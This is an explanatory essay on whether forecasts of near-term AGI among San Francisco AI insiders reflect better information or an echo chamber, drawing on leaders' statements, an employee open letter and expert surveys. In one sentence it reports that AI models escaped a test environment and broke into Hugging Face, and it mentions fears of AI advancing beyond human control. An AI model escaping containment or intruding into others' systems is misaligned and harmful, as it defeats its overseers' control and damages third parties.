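# Short AI Timelines in San Francisco: Inside Knowledge or Echo Chamber?

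## The claim that San Francisco sees the future of AI first

Short AI timelines are forecasts that artificial intelligence will match people at nearly all mental work within a few years. Many people who work in or near San Francisco's AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, make such forecasts. Some of them claim that they expect this future sooner than other people do because they can see it coming sooner. Sceptics say that a small group of colleagues, friends and investors have persuaded one another. Several of the terms used in this dispute are ambiguous.

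### The terms of the dispute

Most of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The same AGI could do an accountant's job and then a patent lawyer's without anyone rebuilding it. Definitions vary enough to move a forecast by years. Kannegieter (2024), writing for the legal site Lawfare, describes AGI as technology that does complex knowledge work at or above human level. Software that could staff an ordinary office would meet that definition but not the much stricter one from Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011. Music Business Worldwide, in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, quotes him describing AGI as a system as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer or politician.

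Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), a collection of essays on the subject, adds that the change would come faster. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) points out on a blog about innovation that AI could have that effect without reaching human-level cognition. A system that discovered drugs and ran factories superbly, but could not argue a court case, might be transformative but would not be AGI.

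A timeline is one person's forecast of when an AI milestone will arrive. The forecast is usually a spread of probabilities, and the single year people quote is the median, the point by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, forecasts the gap between the first AI able to handle 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the first to clearly outclass the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. It gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than one year, a 50% chance that it lasts less than four, and a 75% chance that it lasts less than ten. Quoting only the four-year median leaves out the 25% chance that the gap lasts ten years or more.

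Scaling means improving AI models by training them with more computing power, more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 from the year before, and it could do many tasks that GPT-2 could barely attempt. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves that show how a model's prediction errors fall as training grows. Schmidt described scaling more loosely in a Harvard talk, which The Harvard Crimson covered in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*. He said that as data, electricity and chips are added, new behaviours emerge "one after the other". The scaling laws describe only prediction errors, and much of the argument about timelines is about whether new abilities will keep arriving as those errors fall.

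Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, where participants assign probabilities to the same questions and the organisers score their answers once the outcomes are known. When a good forecaster gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance, roughly eighty of them happen. Superforecasters are a useful comparison group because they are skilled at prediction and most of them do not build AI.

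A selection effect is a distortion that arises when people end up in a group partly because of what they believe. A pollster who asks about fear of flying in an airport departure lounge will find little of it, because the most frightened people stayed at home. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is a century off has little reason to move to San Francisco and work on it. Belief in short timelines could therefore be common among AI company staff even if nobody learned anything or was persuaded by anyone after arriving.

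### "Situational Awareness"

The best-known version of the claim comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), which opens with the line "You can see the future first in San Francisco." Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how to control AI smarter than people, and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs. Others had called these people crazy a few years earlier, he wrote, but they had trusted the trend lines and correctly predicted the recent advances. He left open whether they were also right about the next few years, writing that they might turn out to be "an odd footnote in history" or might rank with Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb.

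Aschenbrenner's forecast extrapolates from past progress, which he counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power behind the leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of roughly 3.2) a year, and that better algorithms were adding about another half. Together they multiply "effective compute" by ten every year and by ten thousand over four years. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, by his comparison, models had gone from a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, and in the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* he called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by then. Hundreds of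 millions of such models could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five orders of magnitude at the old pace, into a year or less, and the result would be superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

Much of this is arithmetic that anyone can check, but not all of it. Compute can be measured, but "smart high-schooler" is an impression, and no formula converts ten thousand times more compute into a step up from that level. The inputs also have to keep growing, which takes enormous amounts of money and electricity. The last step assumes that more researchers would speed up research, though they may all have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments. Two months after publication, Kannegieter replied that the claim of imminence rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, Axios (2024) noted the heavy use of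 speculation but still found the work a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. Aschenbrenner's work soon had readers in Washington, and enough time has now passed to check many of its forecasts against events.

Aschenbrenner wrote that, although he had worked at OpenAI, everything in his essays came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field, or "SF-gossip". If so, the few hundred had no information that their critics lacked, except the gossip. He attributed their advantage to taking public graphs seriously when other people did not.

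### Eric Schmidt's "San Francisco Consensus"

Schmidt named the belief the "San Francisco Consensus" in April 2025, in a talk for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. He said AGI, by his demanding definition, would arrive within three to five years, and computers "smarter than the sum of humans" within about six. He chose the name because "everyone who believes this is in San Francisco", and joked that "it may be in the water", according to a transcript titled *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*.

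The mechanism he described was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. His evidence at the time was that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies reported that AI was writing 10% to 20% of the code in their research programmes. In a March 2026 interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he described in more detail how people in San Francisco expect this to happen. A company with a thousand excellent AI researchers switches on an AI system that can do their job. It can then run as many copies as its electricity allows, perhaps a million, and they need no housing or pay. Because AI research has clear test scores to aim at, the copies can work towards a definite target, and progress speeds up sharply. He said people in San Francisco expected that moment within two to three years. He added that recursive self-improvement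 was not happening yet and that "we don't have the science for that yet".

Schmidt's December 2025 essay of the same name for *The Digitalist Papers* is more careful than the talks. Wladawsky-Berger quotes its three premises: ever-larger models will keep driving rapid progress, superintelligence may emerge within two to five years, and transformative AI will bring unprecedented benefits to humanity. The third is a judgement about whether the outcome will be good, and a person can expect AGI very soon and still dread it.

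Schmidt, in *The San Francisco Consensus*, compares the belief with earlier ones that dominated a profession for a time, such as the Keynesian economics of the postwar decades. In his view, every such consensus mixes observable truths with ideological commitments, and wide acceptance does not make it true. He recalls that many in Silicon Valley were far too optimistic about the social effects of the internet in the 2000s. He also reports that some leading thinkers in the Valley doubt that today's language models lead to AGI at all, that many Europeans are more sceptical about the pace, and that China has concentrated more on putting AI to practical use.

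Schmidt is well placed to report what people in San Francisco believe about AI, but his accounts have varied. In April 2025 he said they expected superintelligence within about six years, or by 2031. In March 2026 he said they expected it within two to three years, or by 2028 or 2029. The people around him may have changed their minds in between, or he may have been summarising their views loosely. In Paris in July 2025, according to *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (Sadki, 2025), he said that the people he worked with had "all basically convinced themselves" that the entire world would change in two to six years, three on average, while his own forecast for superintelligence was "within a decade". A month later he and Selina Xu published a New York Times opinion piece headlined "Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America"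 (SFist, 2025). Fortune (2025) noted that Schmidt, who had been promoting AGI in April, was now urging the industry to stop fixating on it. He is also a prominent technology investor. His remarks are good evidence that a belief of this kind circulates among people he knows, but weaker evidence of what they expect and by when.

In 2025 the joke was that everyone who believed this was in San Francisco. In 2026 it was that everyone in San Francisco believed it, or "everyone I know, anyway". Neither version is literally true. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in London, said in 2025 that AI with all human cognitive capabilities was probably three to five years away, and Schmidt's own essay mentions doubters in the Valley.

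### Who counts as an insider

An insider, in this dispute, is someone who works at a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) or belongs to the social and professional circles around it. Those circles include safety researchers across the bay in Berkeley, at groups such as METR and Redwood Research, who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour and work on ways to control them. They also include founders who build companies on top of the models, and the investors who fund this work. Aschenbrenner's acknowledgements show how these groups mix. He thanks the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, the safety researcher Jan Leike, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, among others, for formative discussions.

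Whether someone is an insider depends more on their contact with AI development than on where they live, so an engineer at Google DeepMind in London counts and a nurse in San Francisco does not. The definition also cannot depend on what someone believes about timelines. If only people with short timelines counted as insiders, "insiders expect AGI soon" would be true by definition. The phrase "situational awareness" makes this mistake easy to make, because it implies that the people who have it are right.

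Insiders also help bring about what they predict, which gives them both knowledge and a stake in the outcome. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October 2026 that the singularity, a period of AI progress too fast for people to follow, was in its early stages. In *Import AI 477*, the newsletter issue that carries the speech, Clark (2026) admits to being both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people making it happen.

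### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about San Francisco tend to confuse whether the belief in short AI timelines is local, why people hold it, and whether it is true. They usually conclude that the belief must be wrong because only people there hold it, or that it must be right because people there build AI.

A local belief can be true. In 1939 Szilard and a small circle of other physicists correctly thought an atomic bomb was possible, while most of the world had never heard of the idea. A belief can also spread from one city to the whole world and still be mistaken, or be right about the direction and wrong about the date. SFist reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told journalists in August 2025 that in a bubble "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth", and gave the internet boom as an example. Many investors who correctly believed in 1999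 that the internet would matter enormously still lost their money.

People can copy a correct opinion from a friend or draw the wrong conclusion from excellent information, so the reasons behind a belief do not settle whether it is true either. They do help an outsider decide how much to learn from the fact that insiders believe it. Insiders' confidence is evidence if they know things that others do not. But if they mostly repeat one another, a thousand confident people add little to the first few, and the outsider has to judge the public evidence.

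One explanation for the belief in short timelines is that people in San Francisco have better information. People who train AI models use them before the public does, see which experiments worked, and hear about spending plans early. Aschenbrenner describes boardroom plans for computing clusters that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion and then to a trillion dollars within a year. Programmers have had a close view because AI reached their trade early. Schmidt, once a professional programmer, watched the new systems write code and said they could do everything he could. He also described a young programmer who writes a specification and a test, starts the system at seven in the evening, and finds the finished work in the morning. People who have had that experience for months may reasonably expect faster change than people who have only read about it. This explanation could hold even without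 secret information, because insiders may have spent more time with the public evidence. If that evidence convinced them to move to San Francisco, the selection effect would have gathered the people who noticed first.

The other explanation is a closed social world. People who already expect AGI take jobs at the companies, befriend one another and hear the same forecast at work and at dinner. Each repetition can feel like new confirmation even when all of them trace back to a few sources. Salaries, shareholdings and a sense of historic importance all reward the belief, and doubters have less reason to join or stay. Even if its members are intelligent and honest, such a group may be an epistemic bubble, where they don't hear relevant outside voices, or an echo chamber, where they have learned to distrust them. Aschenbrenner's own account gives this reading some support. He vouches for the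 few hundred partly by calling them the smartest people he has ever met, and he recalls that outsiders once derided them. A group that takes mockery as a sign of its own foresight will be hard to correct.

Both explanations can be true of the same city, and even of the same person, who may have seen something real at work and then heard it exaggerated at a party. But they lead to different predictions. If insiders have better information, outsiders should move towards their view as that information becomes public, and insiders' forecasts should prove more accurate. If the belief is mainly social, it should follow friendships and employers more closely than evidence, and missed forecasts should do little to weaken it.

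## What people at the AI companies have said in public

Since 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all given dates for advances they expect in AI. They are not all forecasting the same event, though news reports tend to compare their dates as if they were. Some of the apparent shifts in their timelines are changes in what they are forecasting.

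### Four leaders and their dates

Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, he defined it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In January 2026 he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and wrote that such AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", though possibly "considerably further out". He saw a decent chance of the early date and a very strong chance of arrival within the next few years. In mid-2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is the likely result if the scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer". His earliest date was a little over a year away in October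 2024 and about a year away in mid-2026, so it has moved back almost as fast as time has passed. However, he always presented it as the earliest plausible date, and his confidence in the years just after it seems to have grown.

Altman has predicted a different milestone in nearly every forecast. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days"; three thousand days from then would be late 2032. In January 2025 he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and he thought AI agents might "join the workforce" that year (Fortune, 2025). That summer, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected systems that could produce novel insights in 2026 and thought robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030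 there were no models able to do things people cannot (Fortune, 2025). That last forecast is weak if read literally, because a chess program already does something no person can.

Musk has forecast the shortest timelines. In April 2024 he said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, and within two years at most. At Davos in January 2026 he said he expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of that year or else in 2027, and smarter than all of humanity combined by 2030 or 2031.

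Hassabis is a useful comparison because he lives and works in London. His definition of AGI is strict and includes scientific invention. In 2025 he estimated that AGI was three to five years away, and at Davos in January 2026 he gave it a 50% chance by the end of the decade. His estimates are later than Musk's and the early end of Amodei's range, but only by a few years. San Francisco's social scene alone therefore can't easily explain the belief in short timelines. The explanation could still be social, with the industry rather than the city as the common factor, since Hassabis competes for the same researchers, reads the same results and talks to the same people.

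### From AGI to recursive self-improvement

When someone asked Altman during an October 2025 livestream when AGI would happen, he replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that he instead set a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. His post the next day, which Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*, added a nearer goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. He also wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal".

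In June 2026, Anthropic centred its public case on recursive self-improvement. Its paper *When AI builds itself* defines the term as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, which goes further than AI doing a growing share of the work. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, adding that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The evidence came partly from inside the company, where its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. Scientific American reported that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years before.

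Company leaders then began to say that this was already happening. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on a podcast in late July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry and that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer. This differs from the June paper, which said three months earlier that recursive self-improvement had not yet arrived, partly because Amodei was now using the term for AI's growing ability to help build its successors. By November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which he thereby distinguished from what he had said was starting.

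The companies still used the term AGI. In September, OpenAI presented its GPT-6 Astra model as the beginning of the "AGI era", a phrase in the headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). That phrase does not necessarily mean that any model already meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work.

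The new wording makes the forecasts harder to score because saying that a process has started, unlike predicting AGI by 2027, sets no date for checking the claim. Outsiders also depend more on the companies' own figures. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the intern goal, which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

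### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest public statement by insiders, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In it, employees of competing companies wrote that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They saw a real risk that AI's abilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist.

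The signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. These tools would include ways to verify that a rival had slowed down. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that they did not want a pause.

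On the first day, 1,134 people signed the open letter, 267 of them anonymously. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, leaving 18 from elsewhere. One of the smaller employers, Inherent, is based in London, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Two days later there were 1,273 signers, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) listed staff of Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI among them. Willison (2026) wrote in *Open letters about AI development* that by 2 August there were 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

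Many signers were senior. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann all signed. Other signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Employees of those two companies who signed were therefore not defying management.

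Most staff did not sign the open letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relayed an estimate by Andrew Trask, who compared the first evening's signatures with headcounts from LinkedIn. By that estimate, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind, or about 4% overall. The headcounts are rough and include recruiters and salespeople. Some employees may not have signed because they were busy, cautious or opposed to government involvement, so the other 96% cannot all be counted as disagreeing.

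The signed text gives no year, but its request makes little sense without a fairly short timeline. Someone who expected automated AI research in 2060 would have little reason to press for an international pacing system now. But treaties and verification tools take years to build, so even a 10% chance of automated research within five years might be reason enough to press for one. Signing is therefore consistent with a wide range of median forecasts.

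Seventy of the first-day signers added comments, and the few who mentioned dates differed widely. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety testing at Meta, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts thought an "intelligence explosion", or runaway recursive self-improvement, was plausible within two years. An anonymous Anthropic employee said people inside the companies were arguing over whether AI would be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but thought it could become so over the next couple of years. One anonymous signer at Meta thought people had exaggerated the hacking abilities of frontier models.

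Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the text played down the danger. Mowshowitz agreed that parts of it were vague and thought this was deliberate, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad or how near the risk was. The vagueness probably helped gather signatures, but it also makes each one weaker evidence of what the signer expects.

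### Dissenters in the same city

Some of the best-known arguments for longer timelines come from people in the same social circles as those who expect AGI soon. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a typical San Francisco AI house party, which implies that people there expected AGI in one or two years. He argued that the agents of the time lacked reliable memory, could not learn continually from their work and made too many mistakes to replace an employee. But in February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December and had basically worked since. He was writing about programming and did not give a new date for AGI.

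Karpathy gave the ten-year estimate to Dwarkesh Patel, the San Francisco podcaster, who is also a dissenter. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, and even odds that by 2032 one would learn on the job as easily as a person does. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to help with his work and found that, unlike a new employee, they did not improve with feedback from week to week. In December 2025 he was still cautious about the next few years and very bullish about the longer run. He does not seem to expect AI to stall, since by the summer of 2026 he was arguing that demand from AI might make computing power more than ten times as expensive, in an essay that Clark recommended in his newsletter.

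Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu hold the longest timelines of the group. They worked at the research organisation Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a San Francisco company that builds training environments meant to help AI automate ordinary jobs. In April 2025 they told Patel that they expected AI to replace remote workers around 2045 or later. They doubted that a million automated researchers would produce a sudden explosion in AI progress, because progress has also needed more chips, more data and experience from real use, which thinking alone can't supply. They still expect AI to cause explosive economic growth eventually. Their long timelines are some evidence against the view that commercial interest dictates a person's timeline, since a company that sells automation would gain from telling investors it was imminent.

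These dissenters show that people can live in San Francisco without expecting AGI in two years, but they share many of the insiders' assumptions. Ten or even twenty years is a short time to wait for machines that can do nearly all human mental work, and Karpathy and Amodei disagree mostly about how many obstacles remain.

### What the statements are worth as evidence

Sceptics have good reason to discount what chief executives say. An executive who forecasts imminent AGI is telling investors that a company losing money today may soon own the most valuable technology in the world. Altman announced the 2028 researcher goal on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that opened new ways to raise capital, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. Such forecasts also help with hiring. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025),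 Altman recalled that OpenAI's original recruiting pitch was "just come build AGI", and said the idea was so heretical at the time that it filtered out 99% of the world. He meant this as praise for the people who joined, but it also means the pitch selected for people who already took AGI seriously.

A company can benefit from issuing warnings as well as from making promises. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Critics of "Pacing the Frontier" suspected regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules that keep out competitors, and The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found some merit in the charge. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve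 later ones. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The rise is weak evidence about motive, but investors evidently did not see the announcement as a sacrifice. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how short the 14-day wait was.

The reply is that many insiders held these views before they had anything to sell. In an early 2015 essay that TIME has quoted, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was founded months later. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. This is decent evidence that they did not invent their concern to attract investors. It is weaker evidence about timelines, because a person can fear superintelligence for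 decades without expecting it soon. "Within two years" also became part of the message only after the companies had large sums to raise.

Other insiders have spoken against their employers' interests. In September 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". The same month an Anthropic researcher resigned in order to warn that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Fortune (2026) reported.

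A statement is stronger evidence of what a speaker believes when the speaker would be unlikely to make it without believing it. Suppose a chief executive raising money would forecast AGI within three years 90% of the time if he believed it and 70% of the time if he did not. A listener who began at even odds on whether he believed it should be only about 56% confident that he does after hearing the forecast. Now suppose that 1 in 20 employees who believed AI was dangerous would resign over it, compared with 1 in 200 of those who did not. Starting from even odds, the listener should be about 91% confident that an employee who resigned believed in the danger. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the cases is real, so a resignation can be better evidence of belief than a dozen keynote speeches. Even a resignation shows only that the speaker is sincere, and judging whether the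 speaker is right requires other evidence, including how earlier forecasts turned out.

Counting public statements overstates the amount of evidence. Altman's remarks to Die Welt, on a podcast and on his blog are all one person's opinions. Speakers also cite one another. When Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, he linked to Pachocki's essay as support. Journalists then repeat the most striking part of a forecast, such as "as little as 1–2 years", and leave out "considerably further out". Chief executives, founders and podcast guests are also not a random sample of the tens of thousands of people who work at these companies. An engineer at OpenAI who expects AGI in 2040 has little reason to announce it, and reporters have little reason to ask, but an anonymous poll might reach that engineer.

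## What surveys show about who expects AGI soon

Surveys can reach people who have not stated their views publicly, and researchers have surveyed AI scientists, economists, superforecasters, AI company staff and people who work on AI risk. In the most careful survey, AI company staff did not expect much faster progress than other specialists did, which suggests that short timelines are not confined to the industry. However, that survey reached few people at the leading companies. The earliest predicted dates for AGI come from gatherings of people who already took it seriously.

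### The medians side by side

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals in 2022. The newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people new questions about once a month. Its eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's forecast dates for AGI.

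Two smaller polls come from events. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting about threats to humanity's survival, polled their guests in February 2026, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The other poll was at Cerebral Valley, a San Francisco conference for AI founders and investors.

| Date | Who answered | What had to happen | Year with a 50% chance |
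|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,714 of the AI authors whom Grace and colleagues surveyed | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| October 2023 | 774 authors from the same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP's experts | A commercial AI system beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
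| April–May 2026 | LEAP's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| February 2026 | 59 guests at the Summit on Existential Security | AI can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| 2025 | The Cerebral Valley audience | AGI | 2030 |

The LEAP dates make AGI look closer than the experts expect, because they assume that it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the experts put the chance of it arriving before 2050 at 50%, and before 2065 at 75%. Multiplying by 80% lowers those chances to 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. The same figures still imply about a 20% chance by 2039.

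The Summit's guests expected AGI much sooner, but only 22% of them gave it an even chance of arriving by 2030. The middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the earliest was 2027. Although these guests have organised their careers around the dangers of advanced AI, most of them had longer timelines than the guests at Andrej Karpathy's San Francisco house parties.

### People who were in the room for a reason

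When the Summit's results appeared online, one critic called them the product of an echo chamber. He argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. He guessed that those ideas accounted for about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

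An organiser replied that selecting people who care about existential risk was fair for an event on that subject. He thought the memos had mattered less than the critic supposed, because the guests' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, many guests had thought about these questions long before, and many had probably answered the poll before reading much. He also thought the results showed a wide range of views.

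Their argument was mostly about another part of the poll, on which risks deserve more money and attention, where a persuasive memo might well change an answer. Reading a few memos is less likely to move someone's date for AGI by a decade. For timelines, the larger problem is the selection effect, which another commenter raised and the organiser's reply does not address. The Cerebral Valley poll has the same problem, because people who have staked money or a company on AI were always likely to expect a lot from it. Both polls are decent evidence that short timelines are normal in these circles, but neither can distinguish people who came because they already expected AGI soon from people who adopted that belief there.

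### How a question moves the answer by decades

An experiment in the AI Impacts survey shows how much of the difference between the medians is unrelated to who answered.

The team randomly chose half of its respondents and asked them how many years would pass before machines had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked the other half how likely this was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found where the average crossed 50%. This happened after 17 years, in 2040, for the people who gave years, and after 34 years, in 2057, for those who gave probabilities. Because the split was random, the two halves presumably held similar beliefs. The published median of 2047 gives the two halves equal weight, and Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question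 is more accurate.

Asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" moved the date much later, to 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better, they should be very close to being able to do every job. The authors call the gap surprising, and it was more than sixty years in all three editions of the survey. They suggest several possible causes. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. (Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, so many AI researchers seem to have expected their own kind of work to be among the last automated.) Some may also have pictured companies actually replacing their staff, although they were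 instructed to consider only what was feasible.

A journalist could therefore report, truthfully each time, that AI researchers expect machines to overtake people in 2040, 2057 or 2116.

The Summit's organisers asked their guests for the year with a 50% chance, the same form of question that produced 2040 in the AI Impacts survey. Comparing answers to that form of question reduces the table's gap between AI authors and Summit guests from fourteen years to about seven. The guests also answered more than two years later, and the AI authors' median had already fallen from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A further shift of about half that size would close the remaining gap.

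The gap between the Summit and LEAP is harder to explain away. LEAP's panelists also named years, only two or three months after the Summit's guests, yet their median was 17 years later, or about 24 without the assumption that AGI comes this century. LEAP's definition is stricter in some ways. It requires AI to excel in every non-physical occupation, and the date that counts is when most panelists agree that this has happened. But the Summit's definition includes manual work, and several guests wrote that they gave later dates because of robots. One would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. It is not entirely clear which definition LEAP's panelists had in mind, because the Forecasting Research Institute gives a second one in a footnote, in which AI outperforms the top human at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Even so, these differences are unlikely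 to account for two decades, so the two groups probably do disagree about when AGI will arrive.

### LEAP's awkward result for the bubble thesis

LEAP's organisers wanted the kind of people a government would consult, so they invited highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The first three rounds, which began in June 2025, included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for answering and can win prizes for accuracy, which gives them a reason to report their best guess even if it would embarrass them at work. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The AI Impacts team, by comparison, offered a single $50 reward, and 15% of the people it reached responded.

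The design allows a direct test of whether people in the industry see things differently. The team compared four groups of experts, in all six pairings, on 68 forecasts about the pace of AI, such as how many rides driverless cars will provide or how well AI will do on hard mathematics. Of the 408 comparisons, only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 if the groups agreed perfectly.

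On this evidence, people who work at AI companies expect roughly what economists and policy researchers expect. This counts against the view that short timelines are a delusion of the AI industry, and equally against the view that the industry knows something others don't, since either ought to make its forecasts different. The experts disagreed a great deal, but mostly with people in their own profession. One wrote that there was "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the panel's fastest scenario "unhinged".

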